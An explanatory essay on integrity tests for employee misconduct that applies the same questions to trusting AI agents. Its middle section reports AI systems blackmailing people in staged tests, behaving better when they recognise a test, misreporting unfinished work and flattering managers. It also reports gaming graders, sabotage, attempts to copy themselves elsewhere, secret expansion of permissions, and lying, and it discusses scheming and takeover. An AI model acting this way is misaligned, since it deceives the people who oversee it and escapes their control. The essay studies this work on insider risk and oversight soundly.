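# How well employers predict employee misconduct, and what that implies for trusting AI agents

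## What it means to predict whether someone can be trusted at work

When a supermarket hires a cashier, it gives someone it barely knows access to its money. A company that hires a network administrator gives broader access, since the administrator may be able to read private files, change other people's permissions and switch off the logs that would record these actions. Both employers have to decide whether to trust someone before they have seen that person at work. To decide well, they would need to know how often people in such a job commit misconduct, whether an interview, a test or a background check can identify those who will, and how much harm one bad hire could do.

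Psychologists have built hiring tests since the early twentieth century, and some of that work concerns honesty. Researchers report the results as correlations, averages and corrected averages. Readers who take these at face value can easily think a test is much better or much worse than it is.

### What counts as misconduct

The usual name for this misconduct is counterproductive work behavior, which means deliberate conduct by a worker that harms the employer or colleagues, such as theft, sabotage, rule-breaking or unexcused absence. Accidental harm does not count, such as when a cashier's careless counting leaves the drawer short.

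*Current Approaches, Typologies and Predictors of Deviant Work Behaviors* (Zappalà, Sbaa et al., 2022) describes a well-known scheme that sorts workplace misconduct by target and severity. Sabotage and stealing the company's materials are severe acts against the organization, while arriving late or working slowly on purpose are minor ones. Harassment is a severe act against other people, and gossip is a minor one. *The Dimensionality of Counterproductivity* (2006) divides misconduct more finely, into abuse of others, deliberately poor work, sabotage, theft and withdrawal (mostly absence and lateness), because one overall score might hide what leads to each.

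How common misconduct appears depends heavily on what counts as misconduct. *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reproduces results from a survey of more than 9,000 employees in shops, hospitals and factories. About 35 percent of the retail workers admitted to some kind of theft. Twenty-nine percent had misused the staff discount, but far fewer had taken merchandise (6.6 percent) or taken or "borrowed" money without approval (2.7 percent). Taking a long lunch or break without approval was more common, at 56 percent.

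### Three questions inside one word

To call someone trustworthy is to answer three questions at once, and the answers can come apart.

The share of people who commit a given act, called its base rate, depends on circumstances as well as on character. *Integrity Testing for Personnel Selection*, a set of lecture slides by Sackett, a psychologist who has reviewed this research since the 1970s, lists five ways to come by $20: from a friend's wallet in a locker room, from a cash drawer, from a cash machine, as extra change from a salesclerk, and in a wallet lying on the street. Few readers will think all five equally tempting. Sackett argues that the situation can raise or lower the percentage of people who misbehave, while differences between individuals influence which people do.

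Whether anyone can tell in advance who will misbehave is a separate question. In a shop where half the staff steal, a manager may have no idea which half. If nobody in a workforce ever steals, test scores cannot correlate with theft, because the workers do not differ in conduct, yet their conduct is very easy to predict. "Predictable" can therefore mean either that a group's members all behave much the same way or that a test can distinguish those who will misbehave from those who will not.

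Most studies count people or incidents rather than measuring harm, so someone who took a sandwich and someone who emptied a safe are both recorded as "caught stealing". The harm depends on what the job gives access to, and a rare act by a network administrator may do more harm than years of petty theft from the tills.

### The validity coefficient

Research on hiring focuses mostly on differences between applicants. Its basic measure is the validity coefficient, the correlation between a test score and the later outcome the test is meant to predict. A coefficient of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one. Researchers call the outcome, together with how they measure it, the criterion.

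Suppose a chain of shops gives 400 applicants for cashier jobs an integrity test, a questionnaire meant to predict dishonest or disruptive conduct. It hires them all regardless of score, and a year later finds that 200 have broken a rule. If the test were useless, the 200 cashiers with the better scores would include 100 of the rule-breakers. With a validity coefficient of .15, they would include 85, and the other 115 would be among the cashiers with the worse scores. That coefficient is realistic. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) reports an average of .15 for studies that compared such tests with employee records.

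Squaring the coefficient gives the share of the variance in cashiers' conduct that the scores account for. Here .15 × .15 = .0225, or about 2 percent. The other 98 percent reflects whatever the test does not capture, such as the supervisor, the temptations of the job, and luck. For a single applicant, a forecast that uses the score has a typical error only about 1 percent smaller than one that ignores it.

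The test can still help the chain. If the chain had hired only the better-scoring half, 42.5 percent of its cashiers would have broken a rule instead of 50 percent. Sackett judges tests this way, by whether a workforce chosen with the test misbehaves less than one chosen without it. He adds that employers can be only so selective. An employer with two applicants for each cashier's job can select for speed, customer service or good conduct, but selecting strongly for one leaves less room to select for the others. Tests also flag some people as risks who would have done no harm. These false positives make up most of those flagged when the misconduct is rare.

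### What stands in for misconduct

Nobody has a complete record of employee misconduct, so every study uses a substitute. A self-report criterion is misconduct that people admit to. The Workplace Deviance Scale, which QIC-WD's *Counterproductive Work Behavior* describes as the most common measure, asks workers how often in the past year they have done things such as taking property without permission or working more slowly than they could have. An external criterion is misconduct that someone else, such as a supervisor or the personnel office, has recorded. The choice of criterion can change the result substantially. The same review that gave .15 for employee records gave .42 for self-reports.

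External records miss a lot of misconduct. In the theft studies OTA examined, employers caught 2 to 10 percent of their hires stealing, while 28 to 35 percent of workers in the survey's three industries admitted to theft. Part of that gap comes from the survey's broad definition of theft, but few researchers believe that detected theft accurately measures actual theft. Records can also include people who stole nothing. One study treated mishandled cash as stolen cash. Another treated differences in how much Salvation Army bellringers collected as a sign of theft, although some of the volunteers may have stood in places where people gave more.

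Many researchers prefer self-reports for studying covert misconduct because they capture acts that no supervisor saw. But self-reports depend on workers admitting what they did, so a worker who steals and lies about it is counted as someone who didn't steal. If that worker also lied on the integrity test, the two false answers match, which raises the correlation between test scores and self-reported theft without making the test any better at predicting who steals. Concealment can also lower correlations. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1992), in *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests*, expected false answers to weaken correlations with self-reports and undetected theft to weaken correlations with records, but they could not measure either effect.

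If the thieves who escape detection have the same scores on an integrity test as those who are caught, undetected theft makes the test look worse than it is. OTA showed why it can make the test look better if the scores differ. In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 employees have low scores and 500 have high scores. One hundred of the employees steal, 70 with low scores and 30 with high ones.

| Whom the employer catches | Low scorers caught | High scorers caught | Correlation in the study |
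|---|---|---|---|
| Every thief | 70 | 30 | .13 (the true value) |
| Half the thieves, whatever their scores | 35 | 15 | .09 |
| Many thieves, all of them low scorers | 50 | 0 | .23 |
| Few thieves, all of them low scorers | 10 | 0 | .10 |

If the people who know how to pass the test also know how to avoid getting caught, the study can nearly double the test's apparent value. The study can also understate the test's value, and a researcher who sees only the last column cannot tell which has happened.

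### When researchers test, and whom

A predictive study tests people first and records their conduct later. In its purest form, the employer hires everyone regardless of score. OTA describes one case in which employers did this with 3,790 people and later identified 91 of them as having stolen. This design is the closest to how employers actually use a test, but it is slow and requires an employer willing to hire people who failed. Even a study of 3,790 people provided only 91 known thieves to learn from.

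A concurrent study collects scores and conduct data at the same time, usually from current employees. This is quicker, and about 80 percent of the studies in meta-analyses of hiring methods are concurrent, according to Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. But current employees have less reason than applicants to polish their answers, and anyone the employer has already dismissed for theft is not there to take the test. Ones and colleagues concluded that concurrent studies may overstate how well integrity tests predict counterproductive behavior among applicants.

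### Correcting for a poor criterion

Two supervisors who rate the same cashier seldom agree completely, and one month's record differs from the next. Reliability expresses how consistent a measure is, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect consistency. Noise in the criterion pulls the observed correlation down however good the test may be, so researchers often adjust for it:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability of the criterion}}}$$

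In their 2012 review, Van Iddekinge and colleagues found an average observed correlation of .26 between integrity tests and counterproductive behavior of all kinds. Ones and colleagues put the average reliability of measures of such behavior at .69. Dividing .26 by the square root of .69, which is .83, corrects for this unreliability and gives .31. The 2012 review reports a corrected value of .32, which implies a reliability of about .66.

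The result, called a corrected validity, estimates how strongly the test would relate to misconduct if misconduct were recorded without random error. The correction does not improve the test, and no employer will see the higher figure in its own records. The less reliable the measure of misconduct, the more the formula raises the estimate. The higher of two reliability estimates is therefore the more cautious choice, as Sackett and colleagues point out, even though the lower one may seem safer.

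A more serious limit is that the formula corrects only for random error. When thieves escape notice because they are clever or work alone at night, the error is systematic, and dividing by a square root doesn't correct it. The formula also requires a reliability figure, which is missing for theft. Ones and colleagues found 13 published reliability figures for counterproductive behavior and none for externally detected theft.

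### Range restriction

If the chain of shops had hired only the better-scoring half of its applicants, it could later observe only cashiers with fairly good scores. Their scores would be closer together than those of all applicants, so the correlation between scores and conduct would usually be weaker, even though the test had not changed. This narrower spread is called range restriction. Dismissals add to it when they remove dishonest workers before a study begins.

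Researchers can correct for range restriction if they know how widely scores varied among applicants and among the people hired, but they disagree about how large the correction should be. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that hiring the top half on the test itself cuts the spread of scores to 60 percent of what it was among applicants, so the observed correlation should be raised by about 67 percent. When the employer hired on some other basis, as in nearly all concurrent studies, the proper correction is generally below 10 percent. For decades analysts had applied the large correction to both kinds of study. Without it, estimates of how well many hiring methods predict job performance fell by .10 to .20.

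Other psychologists replied that range restriction can matter in concurrent studies too. In 2023 Sackett and colleagues agreed that it can if the old hiring method closely resembled the new test and the employer hired at most one in ten applicants, but they thought it implausible that the typical study met those conditions. They advise against correcting for range restriction without sound figures to base the correction on. That seems right for an employer deciding how far to rely on a test, since overcorrecting would lead the employer to trust the test too much.

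### What an average leaves out

The correlation found in one study of a few hundred workers can be well above or below the true value by chance. A meta-analysis combines many studies, usually giving larger ones more weight. It reports an average correlation and, if done well, how much the results still differ after accounting for chance and measurement problems.

How well a selection method predicts can vary widely around its average. Ones and colleagues combined 443 correlations between integrity tests and counterproductive behavior and found a corrected average of .47, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of .37. Chance and the other statistical problems they could correct for explained only 9 percent of the variation. The average covered lateness and theft, admitted misconduct and dismissals, and applicants and current staff. An employer who expected .47 from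 the next test it bought could have been very wrong in either direction. Methods with a better reputation also vary. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, predict job performance with an average validity of .42, but Sackett and colleagues suggest reading this as ".42, plus or minus .24".

The weighting of studies can matter as much as spread. When Ones and colleagues examined how well integrity tests predict job performance, concurrent studies gave a higher figure than predictive ones, .37 versus .31. But each group contained one very large study, and when every study counted equally, the figures were .23 for concurrent studies and .43 for predictive ones. Ones and colleagues drew no conclusion about which design gives the higher figure.

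### The same questions for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools rather than only answering questions. A company can give an agent some of the network administrator's work and the access that goes with it. The company then needs to know how often the agent will cause harm in the situations it will face, whether tests can show beforehand when or in which models this will happen, and how much damage the agent could do with its permissions.

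A harmful action that nobody notices counts as good conduct in the record, whether an employee or an AI agent took it. The claim that AI agents are more predictable than employees could mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that agents misbehave less often, that they behave more uniformly, or that testers can better foresee which agents will misbehave.

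## Three views on whether AI agents are more predictable than employees

Most people who debate whether AI agents are more predictable than employees are AI safety researchers or security specialists. They reason from analogy, their own experience with AI models and a few experiments, and seldom use base rates or validity coefficients. Some hold that AI agents are less trustworthy than the staff they work beside. Others reply that agents compare well when critics judge employees just as strictly. A third group cares less about character and argues that any person or system with authorized access can become an insider, meaning one that uses that access harmfully, so employers should guard against agents and staff alike.

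### Ten thousand fast workers

The fullest recent comparison comes from a 2026 online discussion that began with a post by Rohin Shah (username rohinmshah), whom the 80,000 Hours podcast introduces as head of alignment and safety for advanced AI at Google DeepMind. Shah wrote that he thinks about using AI for safety research much as he thinks about hiring. More hires get more work done, and he wants them to be more competent than he is. But a new hire may be disruptive, or may produce work that looks good only because the employer is bad at judging it. Shah considered such risks more severe with AI, but not different enough to change how he thinks about them.

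Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, took the comparison further. He asked readers to imagine that a growing nonprofit hires one human worker and gets ten thousand copies, each thinking 50 times faster than everyone else. The founders plan to hand the organization over to such workers eventually. They want to stay in control until then, and they want the nonprofit to keep doing what they would have done themselves after the handover. The workers stand for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and Kokotajlo reviewed their record as a personnel department might.

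Before hiring, the recruiters stage a situation in which a candidate believes it already has the job, is about to lose it and can keep it only by blackmailing a colleague. Candidates often choose blackmail. The founders hire them anyway, reasoning that the test was not real life. Word of the tests spreads, and newer candidates know when recruiters are testing them, so they may behave better in the tests than they would at work. Kokotajlo allows that the tests could also have made earlier candidates look worse than they would be at work, if they chose blackmail only because they thought they were supposed to.

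Once hired, the workers do their jobs well about 98 percent of the time, as far as the founders can tell. In the other 2 percent, they seem to mislead their managers knowingly. A worker may report an unfinished task as done, or vouch for a piece of code and then readily agree when a second worker calls it terrible. The workers also flatter their managers and cheat on assignments more than ordinary staff do. Given a hard programming problem, a worker may find the tests its manager will use to grade the work, write code that passes them without solving the problem, and report success, even when the manager has told it not to do this. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, described similar conduct in AI Village, a public experiment with groups of AI agents. Agents marked tasks in a hacking challenge as completed without doing them, and used a chess program in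 a tournament against other agents.

The 2 percent figure is Kokotajlo's impression rather than a count. He gives no matching figure for people, though he considers it high by their standards. It is also a share of tasks, whereas the surveys of employee theft counted people. An employee who finished five tasks a day for 250 days and misreported 2 percent of them would file 25 false reports a year, but a survey of that kind would count that employee the same as someone who filed one. The total also depends on how much work the agents do. Ten thousand AI agents working at 50 times human speed do the work of 500,000 people. If each of those people would finish one task a day, a 2 percent rate would produce 10,000 false reports daily.

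Kokotajlo worries more about what comes later. In his story, flattery and cheating decline, the newest worker gets the highest loyalty score yet, and the workers help write the employee manual and run the hiring tests. The founders' friends outside the organization still worry that much cleverer workers might plot something later, though they don't suspect the present ones. They expect that by then earlier hires will be running the department that should catch such plots. A few bad hires in that department could recruit others like themselves and eventually push the founders out. Kokotajlo grants that the founders should stop interfering if the hires there are truly loyal and better at the work. But he thinks the founders can't tell from today's workers' good scores which of these futures they will get.

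He also thinks that ordinary human honesty would not be enough. In an earlier exchange with Kokotajlo, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, in *All of 1a3orn's Comments + Replies*, called AI agents reasonably honest and complained that critics unwittingly hold them to stricter standards than people. Kokotajlo replied that nobody would describe a person who behaved like an agent as honest, but also said he was not calling models less honest than the average person. When 1a3orn pointed out the contradiction, Kokotajlo admitted it and concluded that there was little evidence either way about how honest future systems would be.

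Kokotajlo's argument for a higher standard still holds despite that admission, because it does not depend on AI models being worse than people. He thinks an average person would soon find reasons to lie for the greater good if they were in the AI's position, with a million copies, all quicker and cleverer than the managers, and working for a company they did not trust. On this view, showing that an agent is as honest as a typical employee does not settle whether to give it power that no typical employee has had.

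### The case that agents compare well

Other participants in the 2026 discussion thought Kokotajlo was comparing agents with a kind of employee who hardly exists. One commenter answered his list item by item. People fail staged tests too, as in the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments, where many volunteers gave a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Job candidates prepare for interviews, so employers have to design interviews with that in mind. Employees mislead their managers, and many brag about it to one another. Flattery is common at senior levels, and the commenter argued that junior staff do less of it because other people would notice and object, not because they are especially loyal.

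The commenter conceded only that AI probably cheats more often than people do. The commenter attributed this difference to people taking care not to get caught, and was less sure that AI cheats more than people in places where corruption is widespread and goes unpunished.

The gap between the theft employers detect and the theft workers admit to supports this commenter's suspicion of the human record, but it does not show that agents are more honest. If employees are better at hiding what they do, nobody knows their true rate of misconduct, so nobody can say whether it is higher than that of agents. An agent that backs down as soon as a second agent checks its code is still easier to manage than an employee who has hidden his misconduct, but that advantage would shrink if agents learned to hide things as well as people do.

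Kokotajlo replied that a human employee who behaved like Claude would have lost the job by now. The commenter found this hard to interpret, because customers know about the behavior and still pay for the product, and because a company can drop an AI model far more easily than it can dismiss a person. But the commenter accepted that almost no one would use Claude if it cost as much as a person, took as long to train for the job and worked as slowly. The popularity of agents is therefore poor evidence that customers trust them, since many customers may have decided that the work is cheap and fast enough to be worth checking.

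Another commenter made a more positive case for AI agents, based on motive. An employee adding a software feature will wonder whether anyone cares about it, whether it will help them get promoted or find their next job, and whether to leave a mess for whoever comes next. Managers spend money unnecessarily so that next year's budget won't shrink. Employers expect and tolerate all this. Claude's written reasoning, by contrast, is almost entirely about how to do the task, and the commenter saw private goals in it only in a few contrived experiments.

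Kokotajlo thought the record was weak evidence for this, but he agreed that models that have mostly practiced short tasks should have fewer long-term goals than people do. A further reply in the thread questioned how long that would last. An agent that works on a large program for weeks has to consider whether it is leaving a mess that will slow its own work later. A lack of private goals also removes a motive for only some kinds of misconduct, such as embezzlement. The workers in Kokotajlo's story cheat on assignments even though they have no careers to advance.

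The same defender of Claude argued that people can read a model's mind imperfectly, but perhaps a hundred times better than they can read a colleague's. Kokotajlo would say only that people have somewhat better access to a model's true thoughts than to a colleague's, and he expected research to improve that access. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, the security researchers Martin and Mercer (2025) caution that the steps a model writes out may not be how it reached its answer, though they note that people's explanations of their own decisions have the same weakness. Researchers disagree about whether written reasoning will stay readable as training continues. Shah, in a separate discussion, said he had not yet seen the evidence that heavy training makes it illegible by default. Even a partial view of an agent's reasoning tells an employer more than they can learn about the thoughts of a cashier, who can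 keep a plan to steal entirely private.

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a research note that its publisher, the research organization Forethought, calls rough, gives one reason to expect good conduct from AI. The note asks whether a human or an AI system would be worse if either used AI to seize control of the world. That is a more extreme question than whom to hire, but part of the answer concerns ordinary character. People fall well short of their own moral standards. Forethought attributes this to evolution, which rewarded selfishness whenever an individual could get away with it, and to much of life, which still does. AI developers can choose what to reward. They do a great deal of training to make models helpful, harmless and honest, and they can watch a model in training far more closely than any parent or employer can watch a person.

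Forethought does not assume that this will continue. Developers may come to reward a model for tricking them into thinking it has done a better job than it has. Future agents may also learn mostly in automated environments that score them on finishing the task. That would encourage drives such as making steady progress and avoiding anything the task does not require, but would do little to encourage kindness. Forethought expects models for counseling, education or sales to get plenty of training in treating people well, while models for engineering, logistics or IT might get only a little. This is awkward for employers, because an agent that takes over a network administrator's work would be among those with the least such training and the most access. Forethought suggests training software agents inside simulated companies, with colleagues and customers, and sometimes grading how they behave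 as well as what they produce.

It also concedes that although Forethought expects AI systems to have better values than people on average, it is much less certain what those values will be. This matters well beyond the question of takeover, because a better average with a wider spread can still mean more extreme cases at the bad end. As an invented example, suppose that scores for good conduct follow a bell curve for both groups, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for people, and an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 for AI systems.

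| Score below which someone would commit the act | People below it | AI systems below it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a minor lapse) | 50% | 31% |
| −1 (a serious breach) | 16% | 16% |
| −3 (an extreme betrayal) | 0.1% | 2.3% |

In this example, AI systems commit fewer minor offenses than people but are about 17 times as likely to be capable of the worst one. An employer who watched both groups for a year would see mostly minor offenses and might well prefer the AI. The spread for AI systems reflects uncertainty about how a future model will turn out, rather than differences among the agents in one office. The 2.3 percent is the chance that a given model is capable of the worst offense. If it is, all the agents running on it probably are too.

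Forethought still leaned toward the view that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. It argued that people who seize power tend to be unusually ruthless, and can be vengeful or sadistic in ways that an AI system probably would not be. It also argued that a system might resist human control and still have fairly good values. The second point does little to reassure an employer, who needs an agent to accept correction whatever its values are.

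The two camps disagree less than their tone suggests about the most serious risk, scheming, in which an AI system pursues its own aims while hiding them. The commenter who defended agents against Kokotajlo's list added that the evidence so far should not make anyone feel much better about scheming, because present systems are not capable enough for their good behavior to mean much. The same commenter would be optimistic enough to work on something else if flattery, cheating and false reports were the only problems in handing safety research to AI.

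### Treating agents as insiders

An employer could leave the question of character open and look at access instead. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) recommend this to the US government in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. They reduce insider risk to an insider having authorized access and taking actions that can damage national security, whether on purpose or not. US agencies already include careless and well-meaning people in their definition of the risk.

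That definition avoids the dispute over whether a model's false statements are lies. 1a3orn compared models to people with dementia, who may say false things about themselves without being liars, and Martin and Mercer think that language models neither know nor care whether what they say is true. If that is right, an agent's false report may not be deliberate, and so may not count as counterproductive work behavior. Under the insider definition, an agent that deletes the wrong files is a risk whether or not it meant to.

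Pistillo and colleagues then show how much access AI models have. The US Department of War runs them on classified networks, and more than 1.3 million people have used its AI platform, GenAI.mil. Agents that staff build there may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. In experiments, models have blackmailed people, sabotaged work, tried to copy themselves elsewhere, secretly expanded their own permissions and lied about what they had done. Pistillo and colleagues compare this conduct with well-known human cases, including that of Terry Childs, a network engineer for San Francisco who kept the city from controlling parts of its own network.

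Pistillo and colleagues conclude from this that the risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human insiders. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that agents could do the same kinds of harm with the same kinds of access. It does not show that agents are equally likely to do so, and Pistillo and colleagues caution that misbehavior in adversarial experiments may not carry over to deployment. The practical argument depends only on the narrower claim. Many US rules on insider risk refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so programs that vet and monitor staff may not cover AI models. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that AI models may currently be the greater danger for that reason.

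Its remedy is to adapt what agencies already do with cleared staff. They would test each model in circumstances like those of its intended job, monitor it continuously while it is in use, and add controls that limit the damage if both testing and monitoring fail. They would treat approval as provisional, and decide in advance what behavior would end a model's access and how to contain the model and withdraw its permissions.

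Pistillo and colleagues write that the government has successfully addressed insider threats from its own staff. Martin and Mercer, who also want to apply personnel security to AI, are much less confident in it. Martin once headed the British government agency that advises on protective security, and Mercer works at the Alan Turing Institute. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI, they wrote that many personnel security practices have "little solid basis in evidence". In their longer paper, they call the evidence on insider risk flimsy for both people and AI systems. Practitioners are still looking for valid signs that an employee is about to become an insider.

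Martin and Mercer compare human and AI insiders on several characteristics, including whether the insider intends harm, whether an outsider is directing it, how well it hides, how much access it has and when it becomes a threat. Timing matters most for hiring. Most known human insiders became threats after they joined, and fewer joined with hostile plans. An AI system could also change after deployment because it encounters new data, developers keep altering its instructions, or an attacker inserts their own. A check at hiring would miss all of these changes. However, the pattern among people is based on insiders who were caught, and a spy who planned from the start may be better at avoiding detection than an employee who became resentful.

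The checks employers make before trusting someone have only loose counterparts for AI. The document a developer publishes about a model resembles a résumé, and the model's training data are a little like the company a person keeps. A public institute could keep a register of AI wrongdoing, which would serve as a criminal record. AI systems are easier to test than human candidates, because testers can run huge numbers of trials quickly and the systems never tire. But Martin and Mercer expect AI insiders to be harder to catch than human ones, because they work faster, seem strange to the people watching them, and may have been trained on every published case of an insider.

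The known cases do little to support that last prediction. Martin and Mercer list a robot that persuaded twelve others to leave a Shanghai showroom, a model that traded on inside information in a simulation and then hid its reasons, and models that did not play blackjack fairly. They accept that these examples may not involve intent to deceive. They also point out that almost nobody is looking for AI insiders, so the shortage of known cases is weak evidence that such insiders are rare.

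### Where they divide

The comparison depends largely on how well employers screen people. Kokotajlo's story is persuasive because its founders hire candidates after seeing them fail, which sounds reckless if ordinary recruiters can tell good candidates from bad. But integrity tests correlate with employee records at only about .15 on average, so many employers may be hiring with little more insight than his founders have. If so, weak tests are no reason to trust agents either less or more than staff, but they do cast doubt on any plan to protect secrets by vetting AI models in a similar way to people.

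If most malicious insiders form their intent after they join, employers may be able to trust their staff mainly because of supervision, observant colleagues, and the threat of dismissal or prosecution, rather than because of screening. Some of these safeguards are easy to apply to AI. A company can record everything an agent does, and Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check one another, as coworkers do. Deterrence transfers poorly, since Martin and Mercer apply it to outsiders who might tamper with an agent and doubt that anyone can yet hold the agent itself accountable.

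The camps also disagree about how to interpret tests on AI models. Kokotajlo fears that models behave well in tests because they detect that they are being tested. Others have dismissed bad results on the same grounds. Pistillo and colleagues treat misbehavior in experiments as a reason to prepare rather than as a forecast. None of them can say how closely a model's behavior in a test matches its behavior at work.

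They disagree about what to compare a model with. 1a3orn and Forethought compare it with a typical person, and by that standard it may do well. Kokotajlo compares it with ten thousand identical people working very fast. The commenter who answered his list thought this was not so different from running Google, whose chief executive already depends on a huge number of people he cannot watch. But Google's employees differ from one another, and a company that replaces a whole department with agents running on one model loses that variety.

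## How well integrity tests predict theft and other misconduct

Two large reviews, one finished in 1992 and the other published in 2012, combined studies of how well integrity tests predict misconduct. In both, test scores correlated with misconduct, but much more weakly when someone other than the worker had recorded the misconduct. The reviewers disagree about how weak that correlation is. For theft alone, the estimate that best matches an employer's situation is a corrected validity of .13.

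### What the tests ask

The purpose of an overt integrity test is obvious to the applicant. Applicants might have to say how many employees they think steal from their employers, whether a cashier who borrows $10 from the till and returns it the next day should be fired, or whether they have ever been tempted to take something from work. The reasoning is that people who steal tend to see theft as common and excusable, and that many of them will reveal this in their answers. Some overt tests also include direct questions about what the applicant has stolen. Overt tests include the Reid Report, which dates from 1951, and the Stanton Survey.

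A personality-based test might ask whether someone enjoys taking risks, finishes dull tasks or got into trouble at school. An applicant may not realize that the answers bear on honesty. Publishers aim these tests at a wider range of conduct, including absence, drug use and violence as well as theft. They claim the tests measure many different things, from hostility and moral reasoning to energy level. But Ones and colleagues thought most of the tests measure the same broad trait, conscientiousness, which means being dependable, careful and responsible. Ordinary personality tests measure it too.

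### The 1992 review

For *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993), Ones and colleagues contacted the publishers of all 43 integrity tests known to be in use in the United States. They gathered 665 validity coefficients, 443 for misconduct and 222 for job performance, from more than 180 studies, technical reports and personal communications. About three-quarters of the coefficients came from service businesses, notably retailers. None of the three researchers had ever had ties to a test publisher, and they wrote that they had started out skeptical of the tests.

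The overall figure for misconduct, a corrected average correlation of .47, combines very different results. The average was .58 when workers admitted the misconduct themselves and .32 when the evidence came from supervisors, company records or other outside sources. It was .56 in concurrent studies and .36 in predictive studies. Overt tests, at .55, seemed to predict misconduct much better than personality-based tests, at .32.

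These comparisons overlap, because researchers who relied on admissions collected them at the same time as the test scores and usually studied overt tests. Overt tests may therefore look better only because they were used to predict something easier. To separate these influences, Ones and colleagues sorted the coefficients by five features at once: the kind of test, the source of the misconduct data, whether the data covered theft alone, when researchers collected them, and whether the people tested were applicants or employees. They had to leave out about a third of the data because many studies did not report enough detail. The main results were as follows.

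| Kind of test | People tested | Misconduct, and who reported it | When | Corrected validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | Applicants | Theft, outside sources | Later | .13 |
| Overt | Employees | Theft, outside sources | Later | .16 |
| Overt | Applicants | All kinds, outside sources | Later | .39 |
| Overt | Employees | All kinds, outside sources | Later | .09 |
| Overt | Employees | All kinds, outside sources | Same time | .94 |
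| Overt | Applicants | All kinds, admitted | Same time | .46 |
| Overt | Employees | All kinds, admitted | Same time | .99 |
| Personality-based | Applicants | All kinds, outside sources | Later | .29 |
| Personality-based | Employees | All kinds, outside sources | Later | .26 |
| Personality-based | Employees | All kinds, outside sources | Same time | .29 |

The rows that matter most for hiring are those for applicants whose misconduct someone else later recorded. For misconduct of all kinds, the figures are .39 for overt tests and .29 for personality-based tests. The second figure comes from 62 studies of 76,835 applicants. For theft alone, the figure for overt tests is .13, and there were no comparable studies of personality-based tests.

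All of these figures are corrected for unreliable measures of misconduct and for the narrower spread of test scores in the groups studied. Ones and colleagues used an average reliability of .69 for the misconduct measures, and found that scores in those groups were on average 81 percent as spread out as applicants' scores. Reversing both corrections gives correlations of about .27 and .20 for misconduct of all kinds, and about .09 for theft. These are closer to what an employer would find by comparing past test scores with its own misconduct records.

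Undetected theft may partly explain the low figure for theft, but it is hard to say how much. The assumed reliability of .69 may be too high for detected theft, and Ones and colleagues calculated that a reliability of only .30 would raise the corrected value from .13 to .20, which is still low. The rarity of detected theft also limits the correlation. Where employers identified 91 thieves among 3,790 hires, even a test that gave the thieves the 91 worst scores would correlate with detected theft at only about .37, if scores follow a bell curve. A value of .09 is still low compared with that maximum, though less so than compared with 1.

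Ones and colleagues concluded that overt tests do not measure a specific tendency to steal. If they did, they should predict theft better than they predict lateness, absence and rule-breaking, but among applicants they predict theft less well. An employer worried mainly about theft may therefore be buying a test that mostly identifies people who will be unreliable in other ways.

The result for complex jobs looks more promising for sensitive roles. The average correlation with misconduct was .68 for the most complex jobs, compared with .43 for the simplest. Ones and colleagues had expected the reverse, because they thought people in complex jobs would be better at hiding their attitudes and misconduct. To explain the result, they speculated that these workers have less supervision and more chances to misbehave, which would make differences between them easier to detect. But this is weak evidence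 for trusting an integrity test to choose a network administrator, because the .68 came from only 21 coefficients and 2,246 people, and it mixed admissions of misconduct with outside records. Two-thirds of all the misconduct coefficients also came from studies that did not describe the jobs well enough to classify them.

### Correlations near 1

The values of .94 and .99 in the table are suspiciously high. A corrected validity of .99 would mean that, apart from random error in measuring misconduct, the test ranked employees almost perfectly from best to worst behaved. Few psychological measures correlate that highly even with another version of the same measure.

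Test scores also contain random error. Ones and colleagues did not correct for it, because employers have to use the scores as they are. Overt tests had an average reliability of .83. A test with that reliability can correlate at most about .91 (the square root of .83) with a perfect measure of misconduct, unless the two measurements share the same errors. A correlation of .99 would require a reliability of .98.

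According to the same analysis, the true correlations behind the .94 average vary across settings with a standard deviation of .29. Since no correlation can exceed 1, that much variation around .94 is possible only if some of the correlations are strongly negative, meaning that employees with better scores behave worse in those settings. More likely, the corrections or the numbers that went into them were wrong.

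The usual corrections for unreliability and range restriction cannot fully explain the .94 and .99, because reversing them still leaves extraordinarily high figures of about .76 and .82. Part of the reason for the .99 may be that employees took the test and admitted their misconduct at the same time. For several overt tests, researchers used a list of such admissions as the criterion, so an employee's willingness to confess that day would affect both results in the same direction. Ones and colleagues thought employees were also more willing than applicants to admit misconduct, which would help explain why the same comparison gave only .46 among applicants.

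Shared honesty cannot explain the .94, because someone other than the test taker reported the misconduct. Another adjustment may have contributed. Some publishers supplied only counts, such as how many people with good and bad scores had broken rules. In 122 such cases, Ones and colleagues calculated a correlation from the counts, then raised it to estimate what it would have been if researchers had measured scores and misconduct on full scales instead of sorting people into two groups.

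This can raise a correlation a great deal. Suppose half of a company's employees score well and half have broken rules, and the correlation between the two is .50. Correcting for the sorting into two groups raises it to about .78. Then correcting for unreliability raises it to about .95, and correcting for range restriction to about .96. Each step has a textbook justification, but together they turn a fairly strong link into a nearly perfect one. It is unclear whether the .94 and .99 are based on coefficients of this kind.

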